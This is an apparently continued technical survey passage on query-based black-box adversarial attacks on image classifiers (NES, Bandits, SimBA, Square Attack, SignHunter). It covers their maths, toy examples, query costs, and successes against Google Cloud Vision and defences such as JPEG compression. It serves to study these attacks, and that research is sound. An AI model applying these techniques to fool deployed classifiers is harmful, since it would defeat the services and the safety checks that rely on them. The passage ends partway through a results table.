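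The estimate for $d$ is 2, as large as the estimate for $a$, although $d$ has no effect on the loss. The attack therefore changes $d$ unnecessarily. Under an l∞ bound, this doesn't reduce how much the attack can change the other values, because the bound applies to each value separately.

A sign step based on the first direction alone would still lower the loss, from 0.3 to 0.25, because the two queries show which way along that direction the loss decreases.

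### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

The usual measure of an estimate's quality is the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ much smaller than $d$, it is about

$$\cos(\hat g,\nabla L)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} .$$

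The rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and $d$ mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, each has the same expected squared cosine, $1/d$. An estimate built from $n$ of them recovers the gradient's component along each one, so its squared cosine with the gradient is the sum of their squared cosines, which is $n/d$ on average.

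The two directions in the example are at right angles, so we can use them to check the rule. Their squared cosines with the gradient are 0.012 and 0.583, which add up to 0.595. The cosine between the averaged estimate and the gradient is therefore √0.595 ≈ 0.77, a little above the √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 that the rule gives.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) state the same $n/d$ for random directions at right angles in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*. They also show that the attacker can't get an estimate with a higher cosine from the same $n$ slopes without knowing something else about the gradient. NES draws its directions independently, so they are only approximately at right angles. For independent directions of equal length, a theorem by Cheng, Dong and colleagues implies that the estimate recovers a share $n/(d+n-1)$ of the squared gradient, which is almost equal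 to $n/d$ with tens of directions and hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

An Inception v3 image has 268,203 values, so with 50 random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(50/268,203), or about 0.014, which is an angle of 89.2 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 67,000 directions and 134,000 queries. The 32-frame video clip has 4,816,896 values, so 50 directions give a cosine of 0.0032, and matching the image's 0.014 would take about 900 directions.

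Ilyas and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how many directions they used per step. They list a population of 50, which by their description means 25 random directions and their opposites, or 50 queries, but their pseudocode draws 50 directions and makes 100 queries. With 25 directions, the cosine is slightly under 0.01.

### Why such a rough estimate works

As long as the loss is close to linear over the distance σ, the dot product of the estimate and the true gradient is the average of the squared slopes along the random directions, which is never negative. A small enough step against the estimate therefore lowers the loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

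Using fewer random directions reduces the number of queries faster than it reduces the quality of the estimate. If the loss is roughly linear over a whole step, a step of fixed l2 length lowers it in proportion to the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. With 50 directions, the attacker gets 1.4% of the drop that the exact gradient would give. But the estimate takes 100 queries, less than 0.02% of the 536,406 needed for a full gradient by finite differences, so it lowers the loss about 73 times as much per query.

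Successive estimates also add up over many steps, because their errors are independent and partly cancel while their small components along the gradient accumulate. Ilyas and colleagues strengthen this effect with momentum, a running average of recent estimates. The median attack in their main test used 11,550 queries to try 5,775 directions. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, these directions would amount to a single estimate with a cosine of about 0.15 with the true gradient. The gradient does change as the image moves, but slowly. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues measured a typical cosine of 0.9 between the gradients at consecutive steps. Treating the gradient as constant is therefore reasonable over a few steps, but much less so over hundreds.

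A cosine of 0.15 may be enough, because the attacker only needs the loss to drop far enough for another class to score highest. The one-step attack that took 20% of its signs from the true gradient worked on most images, although its sign pattern had a cosine of only about 0.2 with the fully correct one. That attack was untargeted, though, and a targeted attack usually needs a larger drop.

A rough gradient estimate no longer saves queries when the loss is strongly curved. For smooth convex functions, Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that the guaranteed drop per step is proportional to the squared cosine, which is $n/d$. Doubling the number of directions $n$ therefore doubles both the queries and the guaranteed progress per step, so the bound on the total number of queries doesn't depend on $n$. A network's loss isn't convex, so the result is only a guide, but it suggests that the large savings of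 NES depend on networks being nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the source of the opposite pairs, warns that a method so similar to finite differences might scale poorly with the number of dimensions. In the 2017 version of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, however, targeted attacks took a mean of 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on Inception v3. Inception v3 images have 87 times as many values but needed only five times as many queries. The two networks differ in much more than input size, but the comparison shows that queries need not grow in proportion to the number of values.

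### When the model returns only the top scores

The attack described so far needs the probability of the target class at every query. Ilyas and colleagues call this the query-limited setting. In their partial-information setting, the model returns scores only for the top k classes. For an ordinary photograph, a randomly chosen target class will almost never be among them, so the attacker has no target score to increase.

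The solution is to start from a photograph of the target class. To get a picture of skiers labelled "dog", the attack starts from a picture of a dog and gradually changes it into the picture of the skiers while keeping "dog" in the top k. It does this by shrinking a bound on how far each pixel can differ from the skiing picture. Take a pixel value that is 0.2 in the skiing picture and 0.9 in the dog picture. With a bound of 0.5, the attack clips the 0.9 to 0.7, and by the time the bound has shrunk to 0.05, the value can be at most 0.25.

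Each round goes as follows:

1. The attack estimates the gradient of the target's probability with NES.
2. It takes a step that raises this probability and clips the result to the current bound.
3. If the target has dropped out of the top k, it tries again with a smaller step.
4. If even the smallest step fails, it goes back to the previous image, loosens the bound and shrinks it more slowly from then on.
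5. Otherwise it tightens the bound and starts the next round.

The attack ends when the bound reaches the intended ε and the target ranks first. The gradient steps raise the target's probability, and each tightening of the bound reduces it somewhat. With the published settings, the bound starts at 0.5 and shrinks by at most 0.001 per round, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds. At 50 queries per estimate, that is 22,500 queries even if every round succeeds on the first try.

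### When the model returns only labels

In the label-only setting, the attacker sees a ranked list of labels or only the top label. The attack is the same as before, except that the attacker has to construct a score. Ilyas and colleagues use the label's stability under noise, because the more firmly the model assigns an image to the target class, the more noisy copies of that image will get the same label.

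Formally, they give an image the score $R(x)=k-\mathrm{rank}(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid x)$, where $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the target class, and average it over $m$ copies with uniform noise of at most μ per value:

$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(x+\mu\delta_i).$$

If the attacker sees only the top label, the proxy score is the share of randomly perturbed copies of the image that the model still assigns to the target class. If 40 of 50 copies are labelled "dog" and a small change to the image raises that to 45, the score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. NES can estimate the gradient of this score as it would for any other. But with only 50 copies, chance alone shifts a share of 0.8 by about 0.06, so the measurements are noisy. They are also useful only near the edge of the "dog" region, because far inside it all 50 copies keep the label. The shrinking bound helps by repeatedly pushing the image towards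 that edge.

Each value of the score now takes 50 queries instead of one. The Boundary Attack, developed by other researchers at about the same time, also starts from an image of the target class but follows the decision boundary without estimating a score. For label-only methods that estimate a gradient at the boundary, *QEBA* (2020) shows that the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is at most √(n/d) times a constant between 2/π and 1. So if the image is right at the boundary, seeing only labels need not make each direction much less informative.

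### Targeted results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three versions on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, choosing images and target classes at random. In the two restricted settings they used k = 1, the hardest case.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All class probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
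| Label-only | The top label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the commercial price quoted earlier, the median attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,470. Despite its name, the query-limited test allowed up to a million queries per image, so the 99.2% result is weak evidence of how the attack would do against a service that cuts users off after a few thousand.

Hiding all but one score (the partial-information setting) multiplies the median number of queries by about four, and hiding that score too (the label-only setting) multiplies it by another 54. Nearly all of the second increase comes from querying 50 noisy copies of the image for each proxy score. At 50 scores per gradient estimate, the two medians correspond to similar numbers of estimates, roughly 990 for partial-information and 1,080 for label-only. The label-only success rate is based on 100 images, so its difference from the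 partial-information rate of 93.6% could easily be chance.

The 2017 version reports the same 99.2% success rate for the full-information attack but a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the median in the later version. Some images evidently take far more queries than the typical one, which matters to an attacker who needs one particular image to work.

With a budget of 10,000 queries and the easier, untargeted goal, NES's success depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues report that NES failed on 22.2% of images under an l∞ bound and on 34.4% under an l2 bound. Cheng, Dong and colleagues found that it failed on only 4.5% under an l2 bound, but their bound was about 16.4, while *Prior Convictions* describes 4 as typical. With the same budget and the looser bound, defences reduced its success rate to 47.3% when the model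 compressed its inputs as JPEGs and to 23.2% when the model randomised them.

NES uses many of its queries because the altered image must stay close to a particular picture. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) dropped that requirement in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*. They started from a plain grey image and searched a small region that they repeated across the frame. NES then reached the target class on Inception v3 every time, with 1,701 queries on average. The resulting images are patterned grey, and a person wouldn't mistake them for ordinary photographs, so this is a different and easier task.

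### The Google Cloud Vision test

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. It was harder to attack than Inception v3 because it had thousands of labels and no published list of them. Its scores were also not probabilities, but this mattered less because NES only needs a number that rises as the model becomes more confident in the target label.

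Their example was the photograph of skiers, whose original labels included "skiing" and "ski". They started from a photograph of a dog and set ε to 0.1, twice the bound in the Inception v3 tests. The resulting image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. It still returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%. The 2017 version adds an untargeted example, also at ε = 0.1, in which they lowered the highest score of any gun-related label on a picture of a rifle.

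In LabSix's post *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), the same researchers said that, to their knowledge, the skiing image was the first targeted partial-information attack on a commercial classifier. The attack shows that the method could work on a large system whose internals and label set the attackers didn't know. The researchers don't report a success rate or a query count for the service.

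The test, from December 2017, is even weaker evidence about today's image-labelling services. An adversarial image made for one model may fail on its replacement. A current service might also round its scores, limit the number of queries or block accounts that send thousands of near-identical pictures, and the test measured none of these obstacles. It would take a new test to find out whether NES would still succeed against such a service and how much the attack would cost.

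## Bandits and SimBA: using what is known about image gradients

NES draws its random directions as if the gradient could point anywhere, and an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient can't get a better estimate from the same slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues support this limit with a different argument. They prove that least squares, the standard way to fit an unknown vector to a few measurements, is optimal in that case, and that NES gives nearly the same estimate. The second proof is weak, because for 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image it allows the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to differ by 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, while each inner product is normally only about 0.0003 times the squared length. Their attack, Bandits, saves queries by using two facts about gradients that are known in advance.

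### Two regularities

The first regularity is that gradients at successive steps closely resemble each other, which already helps NES. Ilyas and colleagues found that they were still clearly correlated when a single step was as long as the typical l2 bound on the entire change to the image.

A convergence analysis by Cheng and colleagues shows how much an old estimate is worth. Let $D$ be the squared cosine between the old estimate and the current gradient. If the attacker measures the slope along the old estimate and along $n$ random directions, the best combination has an expected squared cosine of

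$$D+\frac{n}{d-1}\,(1-D).$$

An old estimate with a cosine of just 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this sum, as much as about 2,700 random directions on Inception v3. For smooth convex functions, a useless old estimate does little harm, because it adds only one query per step and does not reduce the guaranteed progress per step.

The second regularity is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average, separately for each colour. The averaged gradients still had a fairly high cosine similarity to the originals, even when the tiles were large. ZOO had already relied on this regularity in using a small noise image.

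They also looked for a third regularity, sparsity, which would have let them use methods for recovering a signal from very few measurements. But the gradients were not concentrated in a few pixels, wavelets or principal components.

### A running guess at the gradient

The attack takes its name from bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only what that action cost. Here the action is a guess $v$ at the gradient, and two queries per step provide the information to improve it. The guess starts at zero. At each step the attacker draws a random pattern $u$, queries the model on either side of the guess, and computes a correction:

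$$\Delta=\frac{L\big(x+\beta(v+\gamma u)\big)-L\big(x+\beta(v-\gamma u)\big)}{\beta\gamma}\,u,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\lambda\Delta .$$

The constant γ sets how far the two queries are from the guess, β scales the change to the image, and λ sets the size of the correction. The attacker then moves the image a small step against $v$, clips it to the perturbation bound and keeps $v$ for the next step. This is the l2 version. The l∞ version uses a different update that keeps every value of $v$ between −1 and 1, and its image step uses only the signs of $v$.

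If the loss is nearly linear over the distance between the two queries, $v$ cancels out of the difference, and the correction is twice the slope along $u$, multiplied by $u$. Apart from a constant, NES computes the same quantity from one direction and its opposite. But in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, NES made 100 queries per step under the l∞ bound and 10 under the l2 bound, while Bandits moves the image after every two queries and accumulates the corrections in $v$.

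With the two directions from the four-pixel NES example, the guess after the first pair of queries is proportional to (1, 1, −1, 1), and the attack takes a step that lowers the loss slightly. After the second pair, the guess is proportional to (4, −3, 3, 4), which points the same way as the NES average. On a real network, the older corrections gradually go out of date as the gradient changes.

### One value per tile

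Bandits uses the second regularity by storing one value of $v$ per tile and colour and enlarging $v$ to full image size for each query. With tiles of six by six pixels, it estimates about 7,450 unknowns for an Inception v3 image instead of 268,203.

Suppose the two pixels in each row of the four-pixel image share one value. The loss $2a - b + 0.5c$ has a slope of 1 when $a$ and $b$ rise together, and 0.5 when $c$ and $d$ rise together. Measuring both slopes takes four queries, half as many as ZOO needs. Splitting each slope equally between its two pixels gives the estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

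The resulting step lowers all four pixels by ε and reduces the loss by 1.5ε, when a reduction of 3.5ε was possible. With ε at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the model still classifies the image correctly. More queries would not help, because no pattern with equal values in each row can do better. An attacker limited to such patterns would need an ε above 0.2 to succeed, compared with about 0.086 for one who can change each pixel separately.

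With fewer unknowns, the best available direction therefore takes fewer queries to find, but it may be a worse direction, and how much worse depends on the grouping. If each column shared a value instead, four queries would give (1.25, −0.5, 1.25, −0.5), and a sign step would achieve the full −3.5ε.

The cosine rule for random directions shows when tiling pays. Tiles $k$ pixels wide divide the number of unknowns by $k^2$. If the tiled gradient has a cosine of ρ with the true one, an estimate from $n$ random tiled directions has a cosine of about

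$$\rho\,k\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

with the true gradient, as long as $n$ is small. Six-pixel tiles therefore help if ρ is above one sixth. However many queries the attacker makes, the cosine can't exceed ρ. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about any search confined to fewer dimensions, which can no longer be sure of reaching the optimum. An old gradient estimate has no such drawback, because the attacker still searches in every direction.

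Six-pixel tiles would still leave about 134,000 unknowns for the 32-frame video clip. Later video attacks that build on the Bandits estimator also use the similarity between frames.

### Bandits against NES

Ilyas and colleagues ran untargeted attacks against Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The averages below include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failure rate, l∞ | Average queries, l∞ | Failure rate, l2 | Average queries, l2 |
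|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

Under the l∞ bound, Bandits without tiles used slightly more queries on average than NES, but only because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES also succeeded, Bandits needed an average of 1,214 queries without tiles and 703 with them. Under the l2 bound, the corresponding averages were 2,421 and 999, compared with 2,938 for NES.

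Carrying the guess forward nearly halved the failures under the l∞ bound but made little difference under the l2 bound, where most of the improvement came with the tiles. No run used tiles alone, so the table doesn't show how much they would help without the running guess.

The advantage is less consistent on other networks. With the settings tuned for Inception v3, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images on VGG16 under the l2 bound, compared with 11.6% for NES. Under the l∞ bound, it still failed less often than NES on both VGG16 and ResNet-50. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) reran the comparison on 1,000 images with ε = 0.05 and the same budget. On Inception v3, Bandits failed on 8.4% of images with an average of 1,339 queries, and NES failed on 13.2% with 1,763. Bandits also did better on the other two networks, so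 its lead under the l∞ bound seems real, but on Inception v3 the lead was smaller than in the original test.

### Smooth noise instead of tiles

Tiles have hard edges at fixed places. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) instead reduces the number of unknowns with smooth patterns. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), also used in JPEG compression, which represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. Low-frequency waves produce broad, soft patches, while high-frequency waves produce fine grain. To draw a search direction, the attacker picks random strengths for the lowest-frequency waves, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back to pixels.

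Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension reduces a 224×224 colour image from 150,528 unknowns to 2,352. To test what this restriction rules out, Guo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack within the smaller space. It succeeded on every image, though with changes about 1.6 times as long. With 588 unknowns it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on 56%. Since a white-box attacker has the exact gradient, most of these failures probably happened because the remaining waves can't form a good enough change, the same difficulty as in the four-pixel problem but on a real network.

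The low-frequency version of NES kept half the frequencies in each dimension, which left a quarter of the unknowns. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 100,000 queries, it cut the median number of queries per successful attack from 22,389 to 12,444 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%. This gives some idea of how much a smaller search space helps without Bandits' running guess. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, improved more, and its median fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Smooth noise also got the Boundary Attack past JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, two defences that remove fine detail. Ordinary noise had made no progress against either.

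### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, the attack introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), does not estimate the gradient. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, it discards the direction. It never uses a direction twice. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first attempt works about half the time.

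Suppose SimBA goes through the four-pixel image in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ with a step of 0.1, using the example's loss instead of a probability. Raising $a$ makes the loss worse, but lowering it brings the loss to 0.1. Raising $b$ then brings the loss to 0. Raising $c$ makes it worse, but lowering $c$ brings it to −0.05, so the attack succeeds after six queries, including one at the start to read the original loss. If $d$ had come first, SimBA would have wasted two more queries on it.

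All the directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the total change after $T$ steps of size α has an l2 length of at most $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. The attacker can therefore work out in advance how many steps a given bound allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues note the drawback that no later step can undo a bad one.

The directions can be single pixel values or, in the SimBA-DCT version, low-frequency waves. In one test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a random wave lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a random pixel value. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones if it runs out of directions.

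Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a step of 0.2. The untargeted results were:

| Attack | Average queries | Average l2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits with tiles | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

A few difficult images raise the averages, and the medians were only 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. In targeted attacks, SimBA succeeded on every image with a median of 7,038 queries. SimBA-DCT had a lower median of 4,854 but succeeded on only 96.5% of images, so using low frequencies again reduced the queries needed for most images but made the attack fail on a few. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, using low frequencies did not reduce the number of queries.

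SimBA's lead over the older attacks is less certain than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues ran NES and Bandits with default settings, and NES took more queries in this untargeted test than the 20,614 it took in their targeted test, although untargeted attacks are easier. The Bandits paper had reported an average of 993 queries and a 9.7% failure rate on ResNet-50 under an l2 bound.

Andriushchenko and colleagues later compared SimBA-DCT and Bandits with the same l2 bound of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images on Inception v3, compared with 9.8% for Bandits, and on 12.7% on ResNet-50, compared with 6.8%. It failed less often than Bandits only on VGG-16, at 7.9% against 10.2%. One likely reason for its higher failure rates on the other two networks is that 625 steps of 0.2 are enough to reach the l2 bound, so on a difficult image SimBA can reach it long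 before using up its queries.

SimBA was also tested on Google Cloud Vision and, unlike the NES test on that service, this test measured a success rate. Guo and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images and succeeded on 70% within 5,000 queries. At the price they quote, $1.50 per thousand queries, the attack cost at most $7.50 per image. The task was easier than making the service return a chosen label, and the result dates from 2019.

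### Better directions, and a defence

Replacing the cosine waves with another fixed set of directions is unlikely to help SimBA much. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a set from the main patterns in adversarial gradients. That set worked far better than single pixels but only about as well as a tuned set of cosine waves. This suggests that further gains have to come from directions chosen for each image.

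Later label-only attacks do choose directions that way. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines gradients from surrogate models with random directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the frequencies in the original image to pick a starting direction without queries.

A defender can also make the returned scores misleading. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the scores slightly, without changing the top label, so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. They argue that attackers can average out random noise with more queries, but not this distortion, because it is the same every time. It could particularly affect SimBA, which can't reverse a step it accepted because of a false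 score.

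## Square Attack: random search without a gradient estimate

Bandits and SimBA both build a perturbation out of many small steps. Under an l∞ bound, an attacker can skip most of these steps, because successful perturbations usually change almost every value by exactly +ε or −ε. The best change in the four-pixel example has the same form, as expected whenever the loss is roughly linear. The main exceptions are very dark or bright pixels, which reach black or white before changing by ε.

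The attacker therefore only has to choose a sign for each value. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so there are $2^{150{,}528}$ possible sign patterns. The attacker cannot try them all but needs only one that works, and a single query can test a change to thousands of signs. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, changes the signs in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss falls, without estimating a gradient.

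### Choosing signs block by block

The slightly older Parsimonious attack, from 2019, also searches over signs, and treats the choice as a combinatorial optimization problem. It divides the image into a coarse grid of blocks, allows only changes of +ε and −ε, and looks for block-by-block changes that lower the loss. Then it splits the grid into smaller blocks and repeats the search.

In 2020, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly published SignHunter, which also goes from coarse blocks to fine ones. However, they present it as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient, which are the only part of the gradient that a PGD step uses.

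The four-pixel image, with its loss of $2a - b + 0.5c$, shows why the grid has to become finer. Suppose each row is one block and every pixel starts at +ε, which raises the loss by 1.5ε. Switching the top row to −ε brings the loss to 0.5ε below its original value, and switching the bottom row as well brings it to 1.5ε below, which is also the lowest Bandits can reach with these tiles. Once the attacker splits the rows into single pixels, switching $b$ back to +ε brings the total reduction to 3.5ε, the maximum.

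Both attacks fix the positions of the blocks in advance. If an important region of the image straddles two blocks, the attacks can't change it in one move until the grid is fine enough.

### One trial of Square Attack

Square Attack allows a square at any position. Its l∞ version works like this:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe it picks a random sign in each colour channel, and raises or lowers that channel by ε along the whole stripe.
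2. It picks a random position for a square of the current size.
3. It picks a random sign for each colour channel and sets every value of that channel inside the square to +ε or −ε from the original image.
4. It queries the model. If the loss is lower than the best so far, it keeps the new square, and otherwise it restores what was there before.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the model errs or the budget runs out.

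In the published algorithm, the third step adds either 2ε or −2ε to the values in the square and then clips them. Adding 2ε moves a value from −ε to +ε, while a value already at +ε overshoots and is clipped back to +ε.

Square Attack uses random search, a method Rastrigin introduced in 1963. Each trial takes one query, while a symmetric finite difference takes two. Each query submits a complete candidate that already uses nearly all of the allowed change. Unlike SimBA, the attack can correct a bad choice, because a later square can cover an earlier one.

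The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. For an image $w$ pixels wide, the side is

$$h=\sqrt{p\,w^2},$$

rounded to a whole number, where $p$ is the share of the image to repaint. Andriushchenko and colleagues start with $p$ = 0.05, which on a 224-pixel image gives a side of 50. With a budget of 10,000 queries, they halve $p$ at iteration 10, and the side falls to 35. Further halvings follow at iterations 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, by which time the squares are only three pixels wide. The large squares make broad changes early on, and the small ones refine the pattern, much as a gradient method reduces its step size.

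For the four-pixel image, let each square be a single pixel and suppose the attacker tries $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn, with every pixel starting at +ε:

| Trial | Change to ($a$, $b$, $c$, $d$) | Total change in the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) | +1.5ε | – |
| Flip $a$ | (−ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) | −2.5ε | accepted |
| Flip $b$ | (−ε, −ε, +ε, +ε) | −0.5ε | rejected |
| Flip $c$ | (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε) | −3.5ε | accepted |

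The attack reaches the best possible change in three trials. With ε at 0.1, the loss goes from 0.3 to 0.45 at the start, then to 0.05 and then to −0.05, so the attack succeeds after four queries. SimBA takes six, and estimating a full gradient with ZOO's method takes eight. The order here is lucky, because trying $d$ first would have wasted a query. The real attack also picks its signs at random, so it will sometimes pick a sign that a value already has.

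### Moving the perturbation under an l2 bound

An l2 bound limits the total length of the perturbation, so its values can't all move to an extreme. Successful l2 perturbations also tend to be more localised, with large changes to some pixels and small changes to most others. The l2 version of Square Attack therefore keeps the perturbation's length at ε and moves part of it from one place to another.

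In each trial, the L2 version of Square Attack picks two square windows at random. It erases the perturbation in the second window and uses the freed length to strengthen the perturbation in the first. Suppose that in one colour channel the first window's perturbation has a length of 0.3 and the second's 0.4, and the windows don't overlap. By Pythagoras' theorem, the first can grow to √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 without changing the perturbation's total length. If clipping to the valid pixel range has shortened the perturbation, the attack also adds back the lost length, divided equally among the channels.

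The attack fills the first window with a mixture of the old pattern there and a new one. The new pattern has two halves with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre and fading towards the edges without reaching zero. The attack gives the new pattern a random sign in each channel, scales both patterns to the same length, adds them, and rescales the sum to use the full available allowance. The search starts from a five-by-five grid of such patterns, and $p$ starts at 0.1, so the first windows on a 224-pixel image are 71 pixels wide.

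### Why squares, and why one sign per channel

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by how a convolutional network processes an image. Its first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the filter's output can change by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. It can reach that maximum only where the changed area covers every pixel to which the filter gives a nonzero weight.

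For a fixed number of pixels, the attacker wants a shape that contains as many filter positions as possible. A filter $s$ pixels wide fits into an $a\times b$ rectangle in $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions. With 36 pixels and a three-pixel filter, a 6×6 square holds 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 strip 10, and a 2×18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, among all shapes made of axis-aligned rectangles, a square or the nearest shape to one holds the most positions.

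The argument gives the number of places where a large change is possible, but the actual change depends on the weights. If a filter's weights sum to zero, as in a simple edge detector, adding the same amount to every pixel under it doesn't change its output, so such a filter would respond only along the square's border. The argument also covers only the first layer. The attack doesn't seem to need compact filters. On three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area, it succeeded on every image, averaging 48 to 86 queries.

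Square Attack uses one sign per channel because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which Bandits also relies on. Suppose the slope of the loss is 1 everywhere in a square of side $h$. Adding $2\epsilon$ to every value then changes the loss by $2\epsilon h^2$. If each value had its own random sign, most of the changes would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about $2\epsilon h$. For a square 50 pixels wide, the uniform change has about fifty times the effect.

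### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, given enough iterations, a random search can reach a point where the gradient is as close to zero as desired. The proof requires the random updates to overlap, on average, with every direction in which the gradient could point, but the updates in the final attack don't meet this condition.

A checkerboard is enough to break it. If the slopes alternate between +1 and −1, every 2×2 square contains two of each, and adding the same amount to all four values leaves a linear loss unchanged. (The paper prints the counterexample's signs as $(-1)^{kl}$, where $k$ and $l$ are a pixel's row and column. That pattern doesn't cancel, but the checkerboard, $(-1)^{k+l}$, does.)

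The proof covers a variant of Square Attack that picks a separate sign for every value in the square. It also assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the perturbation, and smaller steps for longer searches, whereas the real attack moves values by 2ε and clips them. Even under these assumptions, the proof only guarantees that the search reaches a point with almost no gradient, which need not be an adversarial example. The theory gives some reason to expect random search to make progress, but the evidence for the final method comes from experiments, in which it needs about half as many queries as the variant covered by the proof.

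### Which parts save queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested what each design choice contributes by changing one at a time and attacking ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on every image, so they differ only in how many queries they used.

| Area changed | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
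|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The full method needs less than a fifth as many queries as the version with scattered pixels and independent signs. Most of the saving comes from changing neighbouring pixels together. Using one sign per channel reduces the average number of queries by only 15% when the pixels are scattered, but halves it when they form a square, which fits the explanation that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

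Replacing the squares with rectangles of random proportions raises the average from 73 queries to 93, a much smaller increase than replacing them with scattered pixels. The difference is still unlikely to be chance, because ten reruns of the full attack with different random seeds varied by only about two queries. The stripes more than halve the median query count but reduce the average by only a fifth, so they mainly help with easy images.

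Even the slowest version in the table needed fewer queries than Bandits, which averaged 727 on the same network and failed on 1.4% of images. So searching over the signs of full-strength perturbations accounts for some of Square Attack's advantage, and the squares add to it.

The starting size needs little tuning. The average stayed below 140 queries for every $p$ from 0.0125 to 0.4. Otherwise, an attacker who can't see the model would have to use queries to find a good setting. In the l2 version, the starting pattern hardly matters, except that giving every value its own sign raised the average from 616 queries to 1,050.

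### ImageNet results

The main comparison used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same bound of 0.05 and the same budget. Each cell lists the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%; 722; 237 | – | – |
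| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
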